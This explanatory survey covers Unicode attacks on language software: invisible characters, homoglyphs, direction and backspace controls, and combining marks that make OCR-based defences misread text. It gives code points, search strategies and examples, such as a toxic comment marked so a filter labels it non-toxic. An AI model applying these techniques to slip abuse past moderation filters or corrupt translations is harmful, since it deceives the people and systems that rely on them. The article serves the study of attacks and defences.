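# Unicode combining-mark attacks on text models defended by optical character recognition

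## Combining marks and the gap between text and its image

A combining-mark attack makes software misread text that people can still read. An attacker adds a few accents, dots or hooks to the letters of a sentence, mostly where the spelling doesn't call for them. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts a picture of the sentence back into text, then gets some of the letters wrong. The next program, perhaps a translator or a filter for abusive comments, therefore works from the wrong words.

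*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) showed that characters which readers do not notice can mislead language software. As a defence, it proposed drawing every input as an image, running OCR on the image, and passing only the OCR output to the language model. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, attacked this defence. It used combining marks, the Unicode characters that add accents to other letters, to make the OCR step fail. Both attacks exploit the difference between how computers store text and how they draw it.

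### Code points, glyphs and fonts

Computers store text as numbers, and almost all now use Unicode, a standard that assigns each character a number called its code point. A code point is written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal value, so the letter a is U+0061. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points, and by 2021 it covered about 144,000 characters. An encoding scheme then turns each code point into bytes. UTF-8, the most common scheme, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters.

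A character's shape, or glyph, comes from a font rather than from its code point. A rendering program looks up glyphs for the stored characters and arranges them on the screen or page. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that explains its design, allows two programs to draw the same code points quite differently so long as the result is legible. Characters and glyphs also don't always correspond one to one. One glyph can cover two characters, as when a font joins f and i, and an Arabic letter takes different glyphs at the start, middle and end of a word. If a font has no glyph for a character, most programs draw a placeholder symbol.

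The gap between text and its image is mostly hard to notice in English, because one code point nearly always produces one glyph and the glyphs run from left to right in the order they are stored. The attacks depend on exceptions to these patterns.

### What a text model receives

A text model, meaning a language model that takes encoded text as input, receives tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, rather than glyphs. *MoTo* (2026), a paper on multilingual tokenizers, describes a common way of building the vocabulary, called byte-pair encoding. It starts with a set of symbols that can spell any text, such as the 256 possible bytes. It then finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its target size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones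 stay in pieces. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, each character takes three bytes, and according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), a tokenizer whose training text contained too little Devanagari uses three tokens for every character. The same paper lists OpenAI's o200k_base and the Llama 3 tokenizer among the production systems that work on bytes in this way.

The three bytes of the word "pay" probably make one token in any tokenizer trained on plenty of English. If an attacker puts an invisible character between the p and the a, the bytes of that character block the usual merge, and the model receives several fragments instead of the familiar token.

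Many older models had a closed vocabulary and replaced anything outside it with a single "unknown" placeholder. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues attribute much of the damage to these placeholders. A byte-level tokenizer can encode any text without a placeholder, but it still produces an unusual sequence of fragments. The effect varies by model. Invisible characters had no effect on several of the models in *Bad Characters*, probably because their tokenizers discarded such characters or because their training text had contained them.

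An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output. Research on these began with image classifiers. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can shift many of them by amounts too small to see. Ordinary text is harder to alter unnoticed, because a changed letter looks like a spelling mistake and a paraphrase often sounds odd or means something slightly different. Unicode, however, allows encoding attacks, which change a text's code points but leave its appearance the same or nearly the same.

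### Combining marks

The letter é has two encodings. One is a precomposed character, a single code point for the letter and its accent together. The other, as *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) notes, is a plain e followed by a combining acute accent:

| Encoding of é | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precomposed | U+00E9 | C3 A9 |
| Letter and combining mark | U+0065 U+0301 | 65 CC 81 |

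Unicode can encode many accented letters either as a single code point or as a base letter followed by a combining mark. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on comparing transcriptions, gives the example of Å, which is either U+00C5 or an A followed by a combining ring. Unicode has both forms because older standards had already given common accented letters their own codes, and text in those standards had to survive conversion. It defines the two forms as equivalent, and software should display them identically.

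Unless an earlier step converts one form of é to the other, a tokenizer's vocabulary can contain two é tokens that look alike but have different bytes, as *TokSuite* (2025) points out. Several tokenizers also split text into word-like pieces before any merging, using patterns that match only letters. This puts a letter and its combining accent in separate pieces, which *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* counts as a flaw.

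A combining mark is generally a code point that adds a sign to the character before it, so the sequence a, U+0308 (two dots), u always means "äu", not "aü". The character that carries the mark is called the base character, and the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* allows it to be any graphic character that is not itself a combining mark. Depending on the mark, the sign goes above, below, beside, through or around the base. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues count 256 combining diacritical marks, the largest group of which runs from U+0300 to U+036F.

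These marks are useful to an attacker because Unicode permits any mark on any base character, whether or not a language uses the pair. A p with a dot under it (p̣) has no precomposed form, but anyone can produce it by typing U+0323 after the p. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a "no drinks allowed" sign, made by putting a combining circle with a slash on the symbol for a hot drink. Unicode allows such free combination because writing systems need new accented forms, and so that the standard doesn't have to list them all.

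Unicode also sets no limit on the number of marks per letter. By default, marks stack outwards from the base, so if two marks go above a letter, the one that comes first in the text appears nearest the letter. If one mark goes above and the other below, their order makes no visible difference.

Unicode permits unusual combinations of letters and marks, but some fonts draw them badly. *Unicode Security Considerations* (Davis and Suignard, 2010) describes common fonts that print a second pair of dots in the same place as the first, so a reader may not see it. Other fonts draw a dot meant for an l under the e next to it. An attacker who chooses marks to suit one font may therefore get a rather different image with another.

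### Many encodings, one image

*When Vision Fails* calls the resulting problem the visualization gap. Write *s* for a sequence of code points and *r*(*s*) for the image that a given renderer and font make from it. Different sequences can produce the same image, so there are *s* and *s′* with

*s* ≠ *s′* and *r*(*s*) = *r*(*s′*).

A person sees only the image and cannot tell whether *s* or *s′* produced it. A text model computes its output from the sequence, and nothing in its design ensures the same output for both.

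The two encodings of é are a harmless example, but many others are less so. The title of *Bad Characters* contains 1,000 invisible characters, though a reader of the printed page sees two ordinary words. The paper also uses nested controls for writing direction to generate 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored orders for a string of *n* characters, all with the same appearance, so a three-letter word has four.

### Five tricks on one word

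*Bad Characters* sorts its attacks into four kinds, and *When Vision Fails* adds a fifth. Each kind misuses a legitimate Unicode feature.

Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), have no visible glyph and take up no space. Some have a function in other scripts, such as the joiner that requests a connected form between Arabic letters.

*Data interference* (2025), following earlier work in linguistics, defines homoglyphs as characters that look the same, or nearly the same, but have different code points, such as the Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430). Unicode encodes such pairs separately because older encodings did, and because look-alike letters can behave differently, for instance by having different capital forms. In July 2000 someone registered "paypaI.com", with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect passwords. That domain name deceived people,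 whereas in an encoding attack a person reads the intended word but the software processes it incorrectly. When Boucher and colleagues put a Cyrillic а into "paypal" in 2021, Google Translate returned the Russian for "father".

Reordering controls exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left and often share a line with English or numbers. Unicode stores text roughly in the order it is typed and determines the display order by rules, which a few control characters can override. U+202E makes the characters after it display from right to left. In an example from *Bad Characters*, a sentence on screen asks the recipient to send money to account 1234. The stored text contains U+202E followed by 4321, so the French translation names account 4321.

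Deletion controls, left over from older text terminals, are the least dependable of the tricks. A backspace, U+0008, removes the previous character from the display but leaves it in the stored text. *Bad Characters* describes deletions as generally independent of the platform, while the paper's companion web page, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, limits them to certain settings, such as text printed by a Python program. The narrower claim seems safer. Deleted characters also tend to disappear when someone copies and pastes the text, so the attacker usually has to submit the code points directly.

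The table applies each trick to "pay". The third column is for software that applies the control characters, and the fourth is for a text model with no defence in front of it.

| Trick | Code points | What a person sees | What a text model receives | What OCR is likely to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 | pay | "pay" | "pay" |
| Invisible character | U+0070 **U+200B** U+0061 U+0079 | pay | "p", a zero-width space, "ay" | "pay" |
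| Homoglyph | U+0070 **U+0430** U+0079 | pay | "p", a Cyrillic letter, "y" | Usually "pay" in Latin letters |
| Reordering control | **U+202E** U+0079 U+0061 U+0070 | pay | A control character, then "yap" | "pay" |
| Deletion control | U+0070 **U+0078 U+0008** U+0061 U+0079 | pay | "px", a backspace, "ay" | "pay" |
| Combining mark | U+0070 **U+0323** U+0061 U+0079 | p̣ay | "p", a combining dot, "ay" | "pay" if the attack fails; otherwise a wrong letter or an extra character |

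The last row is deliberately vague because the effect of any particular mark depends on the font and the OCR program. One dot under one letter may do nothing, so an attacker tries many marks in many positions and keeps those that cause errors.

The first four tricks leave the image clean, or almost clean, and mislead the text model through its code points. Drawing the text and reading it back with OCR removes their advantage. Suppose a system computes *f*(OCR(*r*(*s*))), where *r* draws the text and *f* is the text model. If *r*(*s*) = *r*(*s′*), the OCR program gets the same picture both times, and as long as it always reads the same picture the same way, the text model gets the same words. A poor OCR program would make the same mistakes on both versions, so the attacker would still gain nothing by hiding characters. This only holds when the images are identical, and homoglyphs do not always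 produce identical images, since a font may draw the two letters slightly differently. This fits the results of Boucher and colleagues, who found that OCR stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack they tested, and most of the homoglyph attacks.

Combining marks fall outside the argument because they make *r*(*s′*) slightly different from *r*(*s*), so the defence can no longer rely on the images being equal. The attacker looks for an *s′* whose image a person still reads as the original words but the OCR program misreads. OCR then turns the marked image into wrong but ordinary text, with no strange code points left in it, and the text model processes that text correctly. A translation model, for example, accurately translates the misread sentence.

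This attacker has less freedom than one who can edit an image directly. They can change pixels only through code points that the renderer will draw, so they can choose only which marks to use and which letters to put them on.

The two groups overlap somewhat. Combining marks also change the code points, as the table shows, so they can disrupt a text model that has no OCR in front of it. A letter with a mark can also serve as a homoglyph: Davis and Suignard list "sos" with a combining slash through the o, which looks almost exactly like "søs" with the Scandinavian letter.

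Printing a document removes invisible characters and direction controls, so OCR finds nothing unusual in a scan of the page, but combining marks are printed with the text. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues imagine a legal team that has to hand documents to its opponents and adds combining marks to the printed text. The opposing lawyers could read every page, but a search of the scanned files would miss the words they were looking for.

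## Reading rendered text as a defence

Researchers originally tried giving language software pictures of characters for languages such as Chinese and Japanese, whose thousands of characters often share visible parts. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) first used this approach as a defence in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, where they attacked text models with lookalike letters and then tried to protect the models by supplying the letters' shapes.

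Their attack program, VIPER (short for Visual Perturber), replaces each character in a text with probability *p*, drawing the replacements from lists of similar characters. One list relies on Unicode's official names. The name of à is "Latin small letter a with grave", so à counts as a variant of "Latin small letter a". Eger and colleagues chose a simpler list by hand. It gives each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters one replacement, the same letter with an accent above or below it, such as ĉ for c.

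VIPER did a lot of damage without using any information about the model under attack, not even its outputs. With *p* at 0.4, three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on dropped below 60% of their normal scores. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance at a *p* of 0.1. Toxic-comment filters held up best, losing 30% only when *p* reached 0.9, but even at 0.1 about a quarter of the toxic comments got a lower toxicity score than before. The plain accents hurt the models about as much as the more varied list did, although people found the accents much easier to read.

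A text model normally represents each character by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training, and nothing makes the list for é resemble the list for e. Eger and colleagues drew every character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and used the 576 brightness values as its embedding, so that similar shapes had similar numbers. The picture embeddings helped the pronunciation program a lot but, on their own, made the word-labelling program slightly worse, perhaps because later layers of the network diluted the effect. They worked better with adversarial training, which is training on attacked text. At a *p* of 0.5, the two together recovered about 20 percentage points on word labelling, compared with 12 for adversarial training alone.

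A cruder method replaced each unusual character with the ordinary one whose image was most similar. It almost cancelled the effect of the hand-picked accents, but it did worse against the varied list than the combined method on most tasks. No method restored normal performance under heavy attack.

All of these defences work on one character at a time. A zero-width space produces a blank image but still takes up a place in the sequence, and images of individual letters don't help if the letters are in the wrong order. A system has to render the whole text to handle these attacks.

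### Changes that leave no visible trace

VIPER's replacements are easy to see, whereas *Bad Characters*, by Boucher and colleagues, allowed only changes that leave the rendered image identical or alter it too slightly for an average reader to notice. Its four techniques (invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering controls and deletion controls) all meet that condition. *Fall of Giants*, also from 2021, used 24 zero-width characters against commercial text services.

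Each experiment limited the number of changes to one text. This limit, called the perturbation budget, ranged from 0 to 5. A change was one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swap of neighbouring characters using direction controls, or one extra letter followed by a backspace. An automated search chose the changes using only the model's outputs.

Boucher and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks. Five of the models were open-source:

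| Task | Model | Texts | Result with up to five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-to-French translation | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Translation quality fell as the budget grew |
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Fairseq's RoBERTa | 100 | The attacker's chosen answer came out up to 80.0% of the time, against about 33% with no changes |
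| Finding names of people, places and organisations | A BERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen label appeared up to 90.2% of the time |
| Recognising emotion | A DistilBERT model | 500 | The attacker's chosen emotion came out up to 79.2% of the time |

The other three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Google's Perspective, a toxicity filter. Changes that worked against one translator tended to work against the other. The attacker didn't need to know how confident a model was. On the sentence-pair task, a search that used only the final answer did almost as well as one that used the probabilities (79.6% against 80.0%).

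For translation, the measure was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The sentence "And I think about my father" scored 100 unaltered. One invisible character after the first letter of "about" lowered the score to 19.3. The translator apparently treated the remaining "bout" as the French word for "end" and produced a sentence about the end of the road for the father. In another version, with two invisible characters, one split "father" into "fat" and "her", and the French translation mentioned body fat and scored 12.4. With five, the output was mostly the word "Et" repeated.

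Larger models had not removed the problem by 2023. In the doctoral thesis *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) gave article titles containing the tricks to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and to Google's Bard. Boucher then compared the web pages the chatbots cited for these titles with those they cited for the clean titles. On a scale where 100% means the greatest disruption, direction controls and homoglyphs scored between 93% and 100%, and the other tricks between 18% and 40%.

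### The re-rendering defence

Each trick has its own remedy. A developer can remove invisible characters, apply any deletion characters, and put reordered text into the order it appears on screen. Homoglyphs are harder to handle because someone has to list which of Unicode's many characters look alike and decide which one each should become.

Boucher explains in the thesis that a better tokenizer isn't enough. Even if the vocabulary included the invisible characters, the model would get sequences unlike those in its training data, and reordered letters would stay in the wrong order.

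The appeal of rendering was that one procedure would cover everything. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues call it a "catch-all defense", and their version has four steps:

1. A Python program resolves the control characters. It carries out the deletions and puts the text into its display order.
2. Pillow, a Python imaging library, draws the result in Unifont, a free font that covers an unusually large share of Unicode.
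3. Tesseract, an open-source OCR program that the researchers had tuned on Unifont, reads the picture.
4. The text model receives Tesseract's output in place of the original text.

If an attacker writes "pay" with a Cyrillic а, the first step changes nothing because the word contains no control characters. Pillow then draws a shape that looks like a Latin a, and Tesseract normally reads it as one, so the text model receives an ordinary English word. If the attacker instead hides an x and a backspace in the word, the first step removes both before Pillow draws anything.

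Boucher and colleagues tested the procedure on the 500 sentences they had already attacked with each trick, then gave the results to the same English-to-French translator. The defence stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack, and most homoglyph attacks. Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than ordinary letters, so the protection weakened as the number of homoglyphs grew.

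The defence lowered the baseline BLEU score by 6.2% even without an attack, because Tesseract sometimes misread clean text. The researchers expected better OCR to reduce this loss. Every input must also be rendered as an image and read back by OCR, but the model needs no retraining, so a company could put the defence in front of a model already in service.

OCR probably contributed less to this result than it seems. The first step should undo the deletion and reordering attacks by itself, before there is an image to read. That leaves invisible characters, which a simple filter can also remove, and homoglyphs, against which the defence was imperfect. The text was also easy to read, since it was clean print in a single font that Tesseract had been tuned for. This is reasonable for a defence, because the defender chooses the font, but it shows little about how well Tesseract reads letters that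 look slightly wrong.

### A translator that works from pictures

OCR turns the picture back into text, and every mistake it makes reaches the text model. A visual text model avoids this step by taking the picture itself as input. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) built a translator of this kind to cope with typing errors and spelling variation, not for security.

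Their program draws each sentence as a greyscale strip and cuts it into overlapping slices, usually 15 to 30 pixels wide and starting about 10 pixels apart. A small image-processing network turns each slice into a list of numbers, and these lists replace the token embeddings in an otherwise standard translation model. The network and the translation model train together on pairs of sentences, and the input side has no vocabulary.

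An accent changes only the few slices that contain it, and only slightly, so it doesn't break up a word as it can in a tokenizer.

The design lost little accuracy on clean text. Salesky and colleagues trained translation models from seven languages into English on about 200,000 sentence pairs per language, taken from TED talks. The visual models scored at most 1.3 BLEU points below the text models, and for German they scored 1.5 points higher. Training took about twice as long with the usual spacing of slices.

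The researchers then added noise to the test sentences. They replaced Russian letters with Latin lookalikes, swapped neighbouring letters in German words, and wrote French and German in "leetspeak", the internet style that puts digits in place of letters. In Arabic they added the vowel marks that everyday writing leaves out. These are the BLEU scores with noise in every word that could take it:

| Noise | Text model, clean | Text model, noisy | Visual model, clean | Visual model, noisy |
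|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic vowel marks | 32.1 | 1.7 | 31.6 | 25.2 |
| Latin lookalikes in Russian | 25.4 | 1.6 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Swapped letters in German | 33.6 | 1.9 | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| Leetspeak in French | 36.7 | 0.3 | 36.2 | 0.7 |
| Leetspeak in German | 33.6 | 0.7 | 35.1 | 1.2 |

The Arabic test comes closest to a combining-mark attack, because Unicode encodes the vowel signs as combining marks. These marks add only 1% to 5% to the pixels of a sentence. For one marked sentence, the visual model produced the nearly correct "I'm a Canadian, and I'm the youngest of my seven sisters", while the text model produced "We grew up as a teacher, and we gave me a hug." The text model lost about 30 points to the marks. Salesky and colleagues write that the visual model lost at most 4, although the scores in their table imply a loss of 6.4.

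Salesky and colleagues also tested whether a spellchecker would help the text models. It raised the score for French with swapped letters from 2.4 to 23.8, but the score for Arabic with vowel marks only rose from 1.7 to 2.1. Spellcheckers do well on the kinds of error they were designed to fix, but Salesky and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate every kind. A visual model doesn't need a list of expected errors. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues suggest that such a model may be the better defence for a new system, since it doesn't need a separate OCR program.

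### Two premises

Written out, the case for rendering is short:

1. If two texts produce the same image, the defended model receives the same input for both.
2. An attacker who can change only the text cannot usefully change the image without making it hard for people to read.
3. So, as long as people can still read the original words, the defended model will process them correctly.

The premise about equal images holds for both OCR and visual text models, but it doesn't apply to text with added marks, because the marks change the image.

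For a text *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the set of all texts whose image is identical to that of *s*, and let *R*(*s*) be the set of all texts that people read as *s*. *R*(*s*) contains all of *V*(*s*) but is much larger. For "pay", it includes "p̣ay" and "paý". *When Vision Fails*, by Boucher and colleagues, formally requires defences to pass all encodings with the same image to the model in the same form, which covers *V*(*s*). A user who wants the model to understand whatever a person can read needs the same guarantee for all of *R*(*s*), and only the premise about readability could supply it.

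That premise was plausible. Researchers already knew that small changes to an image could make OCR fail. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) studied such attacks and noted that they are harder than attacks on image classifiers, because modern OCR reads a line as a sequence instead of identifying letters one by one. A later attack hid its changes in a watermark. But these attackers could edit the image directly, and it was reasonable to suppose that someone limited to text would lack such fine control.

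The experiments did little to test the supposition. The 500 sentences in *Bad Characters* came from a search against the undefended translator. The search kept changes that spoiled the translation of the raw text and dropped those that had little effect on it, even if they would have confused Tesseract. The test therefore showed that the defence stopped attacks designed for the undefended translator. An adaptive attack, optimised against the defended system, would render each candidate, run OCR on it, translate the result, and keep the changes that made the translation worse.

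The attacks were not chosen to fool Tesseract. This hardly matters for three of the four tricks, since they are assumed to leave the rendered image unchanged, which already predicts the defence's perfect score. But homoglyphs can change the image slightly, and Tesseract misread some of them. A search that included Tesseract could have looked for more, so the measured success against homoglyphs is best taken as an upper limit on how well the defence would do against a determined attacker.

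The noise tests of Salesky and colleagues have a similar limitation. The tests add noise to words at random and measure the average result, which is right for typing errors, but an attacker looks for the worst result. Suppose an attacker can add one of the 112 marks from U+0300 to U+036F to any one letter of a 40-letter sentence, giving 4,480 possible versions. If only one version in a thousand made the model fail, the model would pass nearly every random test, but an attacker who tried every version could expect to find four or five that worked.

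The Arabic result is also weaker evidence than it looks because the software that added the vowel marks put them where Arabic spelling calls for them. A combining-mark attack puts marks on letters that don't normally carry them, so a model that handles correct vowel marks well could still fail on an English t with a hook under it.

Salesky and colleagues found some evidence against the readability premise as early as 2021, when they tested visual models on leetspeak, which changes the rendered image but which they cite as something people can read. With every suitable word in leetspeak, their model could not read text that people apparently still could. It scored 0.7 for French, barely better than the text model. Leetspeak throughout a sentence is a far heavier change than a few accents, however, and when it affected 30% of words or fewer, the visual models kept a lead of more than 5 points.

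None of the four tricks in *Bad Characters* used combining marks, because Boucher and colleagues required changes to go unnoticed and so set aside other kinds of text attack, which leave visible traces. This rule makes sense if the reader must suspect nothing. It matters much less to someone posting abuse, who wants the message to get past the filter and be read by the target, and who loses little if a few letters have odd accents. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues dropped the rule and required only that people could still read the text.

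## How combining marks make OCR misread

Combining marks give an attacker who can submit only text crude control over the image that the OCR system reads. When the text is rendered, each mark adds a small, fully black shape at a roughly fixed position relative to the preceding letter. The attacker chooses which marks to add and which letters to add them to.

In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues used the 73 combining marks that the font Arial Unicode MS supports (U+0300 to U+0346, plus U+0360 and U+0361, which each span two letters). A 24-character sentence has 24 places for a mark, counting spaces and punctuation, so one mark can produce up to 1,752 different images. Five marks can produce more than 10¹⁴. That is too many to try one by one, so an automated search chooses the marks using only the system's outputs. In several published examples, a mark on the space between two words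 looks like a hyphen or a comma.

### One sentence, stage by stage

Boucher and colleagues attacked a system that rendered comments as images, read the images with Microsoft's OCR model TrOCR, and passed the resulting text to IBM's toxic-comment classifier. One comment, "Your house is ugly, too.", is labeled toxic in a dataset of Wikipedia discussion comments. When they added combining marks to "Your" and "ugly", the system classified the comment as non-toxic.

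The paper includes the marked sentence and its labels but not the code points or TrOCR's output, so the middle of this table is a plausible reconstruction.

| Stage | Content | Published or illustrative |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | "Your house is ugly, too.", labelled toxic | Published |
| Code points | U+0328 (a small hook) after the o, U+0308 (two dots) after the u of "ugly", U+0306 (a curve) after the g | Illustrative |
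| Image | The sentence with small marks on "Your" and "ugly" | Published |
| OCR output | "Yqur house is iigly, too." | Illustrative |
| Tokens | "Y", "qur", "house", "is", "ii", "gly" and the rest | Illustrative |
| Classifier's label | Not toxic | Published |

In this reconstruction, the text grows from 24 code points to 27. The hook makes the o look something like a q, and the two dots make the u look like a pair of i's.

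The paper doesn't give the classifier's label for the unmarked sentence either. The defended classifier classified most unmarked comments correctly, so the marks probably changed the label.

The attack can also make the system label a harmless comment toxic, as it did with a marked version of "Pic of the day Wednesday". Two of the marks are on the i and c of "Pic", and TrOCR may have read the word as "Pig", but that is a guess.

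### Why TrOCR goes wrong

OCR software can't ignore small shapes, because they help it tell letters apart. A dot helps distinguish i from l, a short bar t from l, and a tail Q from O. A model learns which small shapes matter from its training text, which may contain very few examples of a g with a curve over it. TrOCR's initial training, for example, used 684 million lines of English, according to *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022).

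The same paper describes how TrOCR works. It resizes the image of a line to 384 by 384 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches. An image network turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a language model then writes the text one piece of a word at a time. Like other models of this type, it bases each choice on both the image and the text it has written so far. It chooses from 50,265 pieces, according to *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement* (2025).

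TrOCR can output several letters as a single piece, so one mark can cause several errors. For example, it may output "ugly" as one piece. If a mark makes that piece harder to recognize, the model may output a different one and get several letters wrong at once. The wrong piece then influences the next prediction.

Boucher and colleagues measured the errors with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. They compared TrOCR's output with both the marked and the unmarked text. The output would stay close to the unmarked text if TrOCR ignored the marks, and close to the marked text if it transcribed them. Both distances grew as the perturbation budget rose, so the researchers concluded that TrOCR neither removes the marks nor recognises them.

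The growth alone doesn't quite prove this. If TrOCR read an e with a combining accent correctly but wrote it as the precomposed é, the output would be one edit from the unmarked text and two from the marked text, so both distances would grow without any misreading. But five such accents would put the output at most 10 edits from the marked text, and the paper reports an average of 12 at a budget of five. Dropping all five marks would account for only five of those edits, leaving at least seven other errors, so the conclusion seems right.

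Other OCR systems often drop accents. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) tested six systems on Lakota, a Native American language, without training them on it. GLM-OCR missed 85% of the accents but got only 2.75% of the base letters wrong. Tesseract did about as badly on the accents and got 28% of the base letters wrong. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) found that Tesseract usually leaves out the vowel marks in Arabic manuscripts altogether.

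An OCR system that dropped every mark and kept every letter would defeat the attack without being designed to. The Lakota figures don't show that GLM-OCR would do this, because the accents were ordinary ones in their proper places, while an attacker looks for marks that make OCR misread the letter underneath.

Language models can also make OCR less faithful to unusual text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared traditional OCR with five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on Ancient Greek and Arabic text with altered characters. All five were less faithful to the displayed text than the traditional systems were. Such models can produce fluent text that isn't on the page. TrOCR also uses a language model to write its output, so it may do the same to some extent.

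### From a wrong letter to a wrong label

The word "ugly" is common enough that a tokenizer probably has a single token for it, and a toxicity classifier's training data probably includes that token in many insults. "Iigly" has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments such as "ii" and "gly", which give the classifier almost no evidence of abuse. A translation model has to infer the word from its context or copy the fragments into the translation.

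After OCR, the text contains no strange code points for a filter to catch. A spellchecker might restore "iigly" to "ugly", but it would not correct "Pig", which is a real word and gets its usual token.

A few misread words can reverse a classifier's result. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov altered the image of a favourable film review so that Tesseract read "fun" as "junk" and "world's" as "worst", among other changes. The review's positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07. For a set of longer reviews, changing 1% to 2% of the words brought another classifier's confidence in the correct label below 0.01. Song and Shmatikov chose the most damaging words by studying the classifier directly, so a combining-mark attack might need to make OCR misread more words.

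### Attacks that edit pixels

Song and Shmatikov used gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Their program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring Tesseract's reading closer to a text they had chosen, while keeping the image close to the original. They tried to make Tesseract read 120 words as their opposites, such as "hire" as "fire", in 16 font styles. They succeeded 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the style. In an email about troops in Afghanistan, they made Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places.

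Faint grey specks can be conspicuous on a white page, so Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, hid the changes inside a grey watermark. They attacked Calamari-OCR, an open-source program, and every attempt produced the word the attacker had chosen. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) had already used watermarks against a Chinese OCR model, and Tesseract also misread some of its images.

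Gradients require access to the model's weights. A pixel attack can do without them, as Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, showed on a newer model, but the earlier attacks all used them. A combining-mark attack has different requirements:

| | Pixel edits (Song and Shmatikov) | Watermarks (Chen and colleagues) | Combining marks (Boucher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
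| What the attacker supplies | An image | An image | Text, or a printed page |
| What the attacker needs | The model's weights and the preprocessing steps | The model's weights | The system's outputs |
| Who draws the text | The attacker | The attacker | Usually the defender |
| Aim | A chosen wrong text | A chosen wrong text | A worse output or a wrong label |

An attacker who uses combining marks gives up precision, but this matters less when the goal is only to make OCR fail, which is much easier than making it produce a particular word. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (Beerens, 2023) reports attacks that edited the pixels of handwritten text to mislead TrOCR. Attacks meant only to cause errors could produce more errors than the text had characters, while attacks meant to produce one specific wrong token succeeded about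 25% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested plain watermarks that they had not optimised. Calamari-OCR's accuracy fell from 100% to 7% for text in Courier, and to between 53% and 77% in four other fonts. Adding ink near the letters can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, at least with an older OCR model. A combining mark covers far less of the page than a watermark, but the attacker can choose its shape and position.

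When Chen and colleagues moved the watermark in their experiments about 10 pixels to the right of the target letter, the attack's success rate fell below 50% in every font except Courier. This suggests that combining marks that touch a letter may disrupt OCR more than marks that float above it. The set used in *When Vision Fails* includes several that go through the letter, such as the long slash U+0338.

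Song and Shmatikov found that their images didn't fool another OCR program, OCRopus, partly because it turns every pixel pure black or pure white, which incidentally erases faint pixel edits. Combining marks may be more likely to survive this step because fonts already draw them in black.

Printing causes similar problems for pixel edits. Song and Shmatikov got Tesseract to read "superiority" as "inferiority" in one printed and scanned image, but the change had to be about five times as large as in the purely digital version, and Tesseract often rejected such noisy images. Accents should survive scanning about as well as full stops and commas do, though neither paper tested this.

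### Printed legal disclosures

*When Vision Fails* describes a legal scenario that relies on this durability, in which a team marks its printed disclosures so that the other side can't search the scans. The team would only have to mark the names and phrases that its opponents are likely to look for. The opponents can't delete the marks before running OCR because printed pages contain no code points.

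The disclosing team renders the text itself, so it can choose a font and size in which the marks cause the most OCR errors. But it probably doesn't know which OCR program the other side will use, so it can't adjust the marks to that program's mistakes. If the program drops the marks and keeps the letters, searches will still work.

Boucher and colleagues suggest this only as a possible use and report no experiment with printed pages. Lawyers would also notice odd accents on page after page and might ask for the original files. Still, many automated tools depend on OCR text. Mahfouz writes in *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* that the standard arrangement for AI contract review gives a model both an image of the document and a separate OCR transcript. A misread name would enter the transcript, although the model could in principle check it against the image.

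### Fonts, canvases and split lines

Boucher and colleagues treat the font, the size and the handling of long text almost as settings of a model that reads rendered text, and say that anyone who publishes such a model should specify them.

The font determines where a mark goes, how thick it is and whether it touches the letter. The same font can also affect two OCR systems in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues found regular Courier the easiest font to attack, which they attributed to its thin lines. Song and Shmatikov attacked a different OCR program, and of the 16 styles, regular Courier gave them their lowest success rate.

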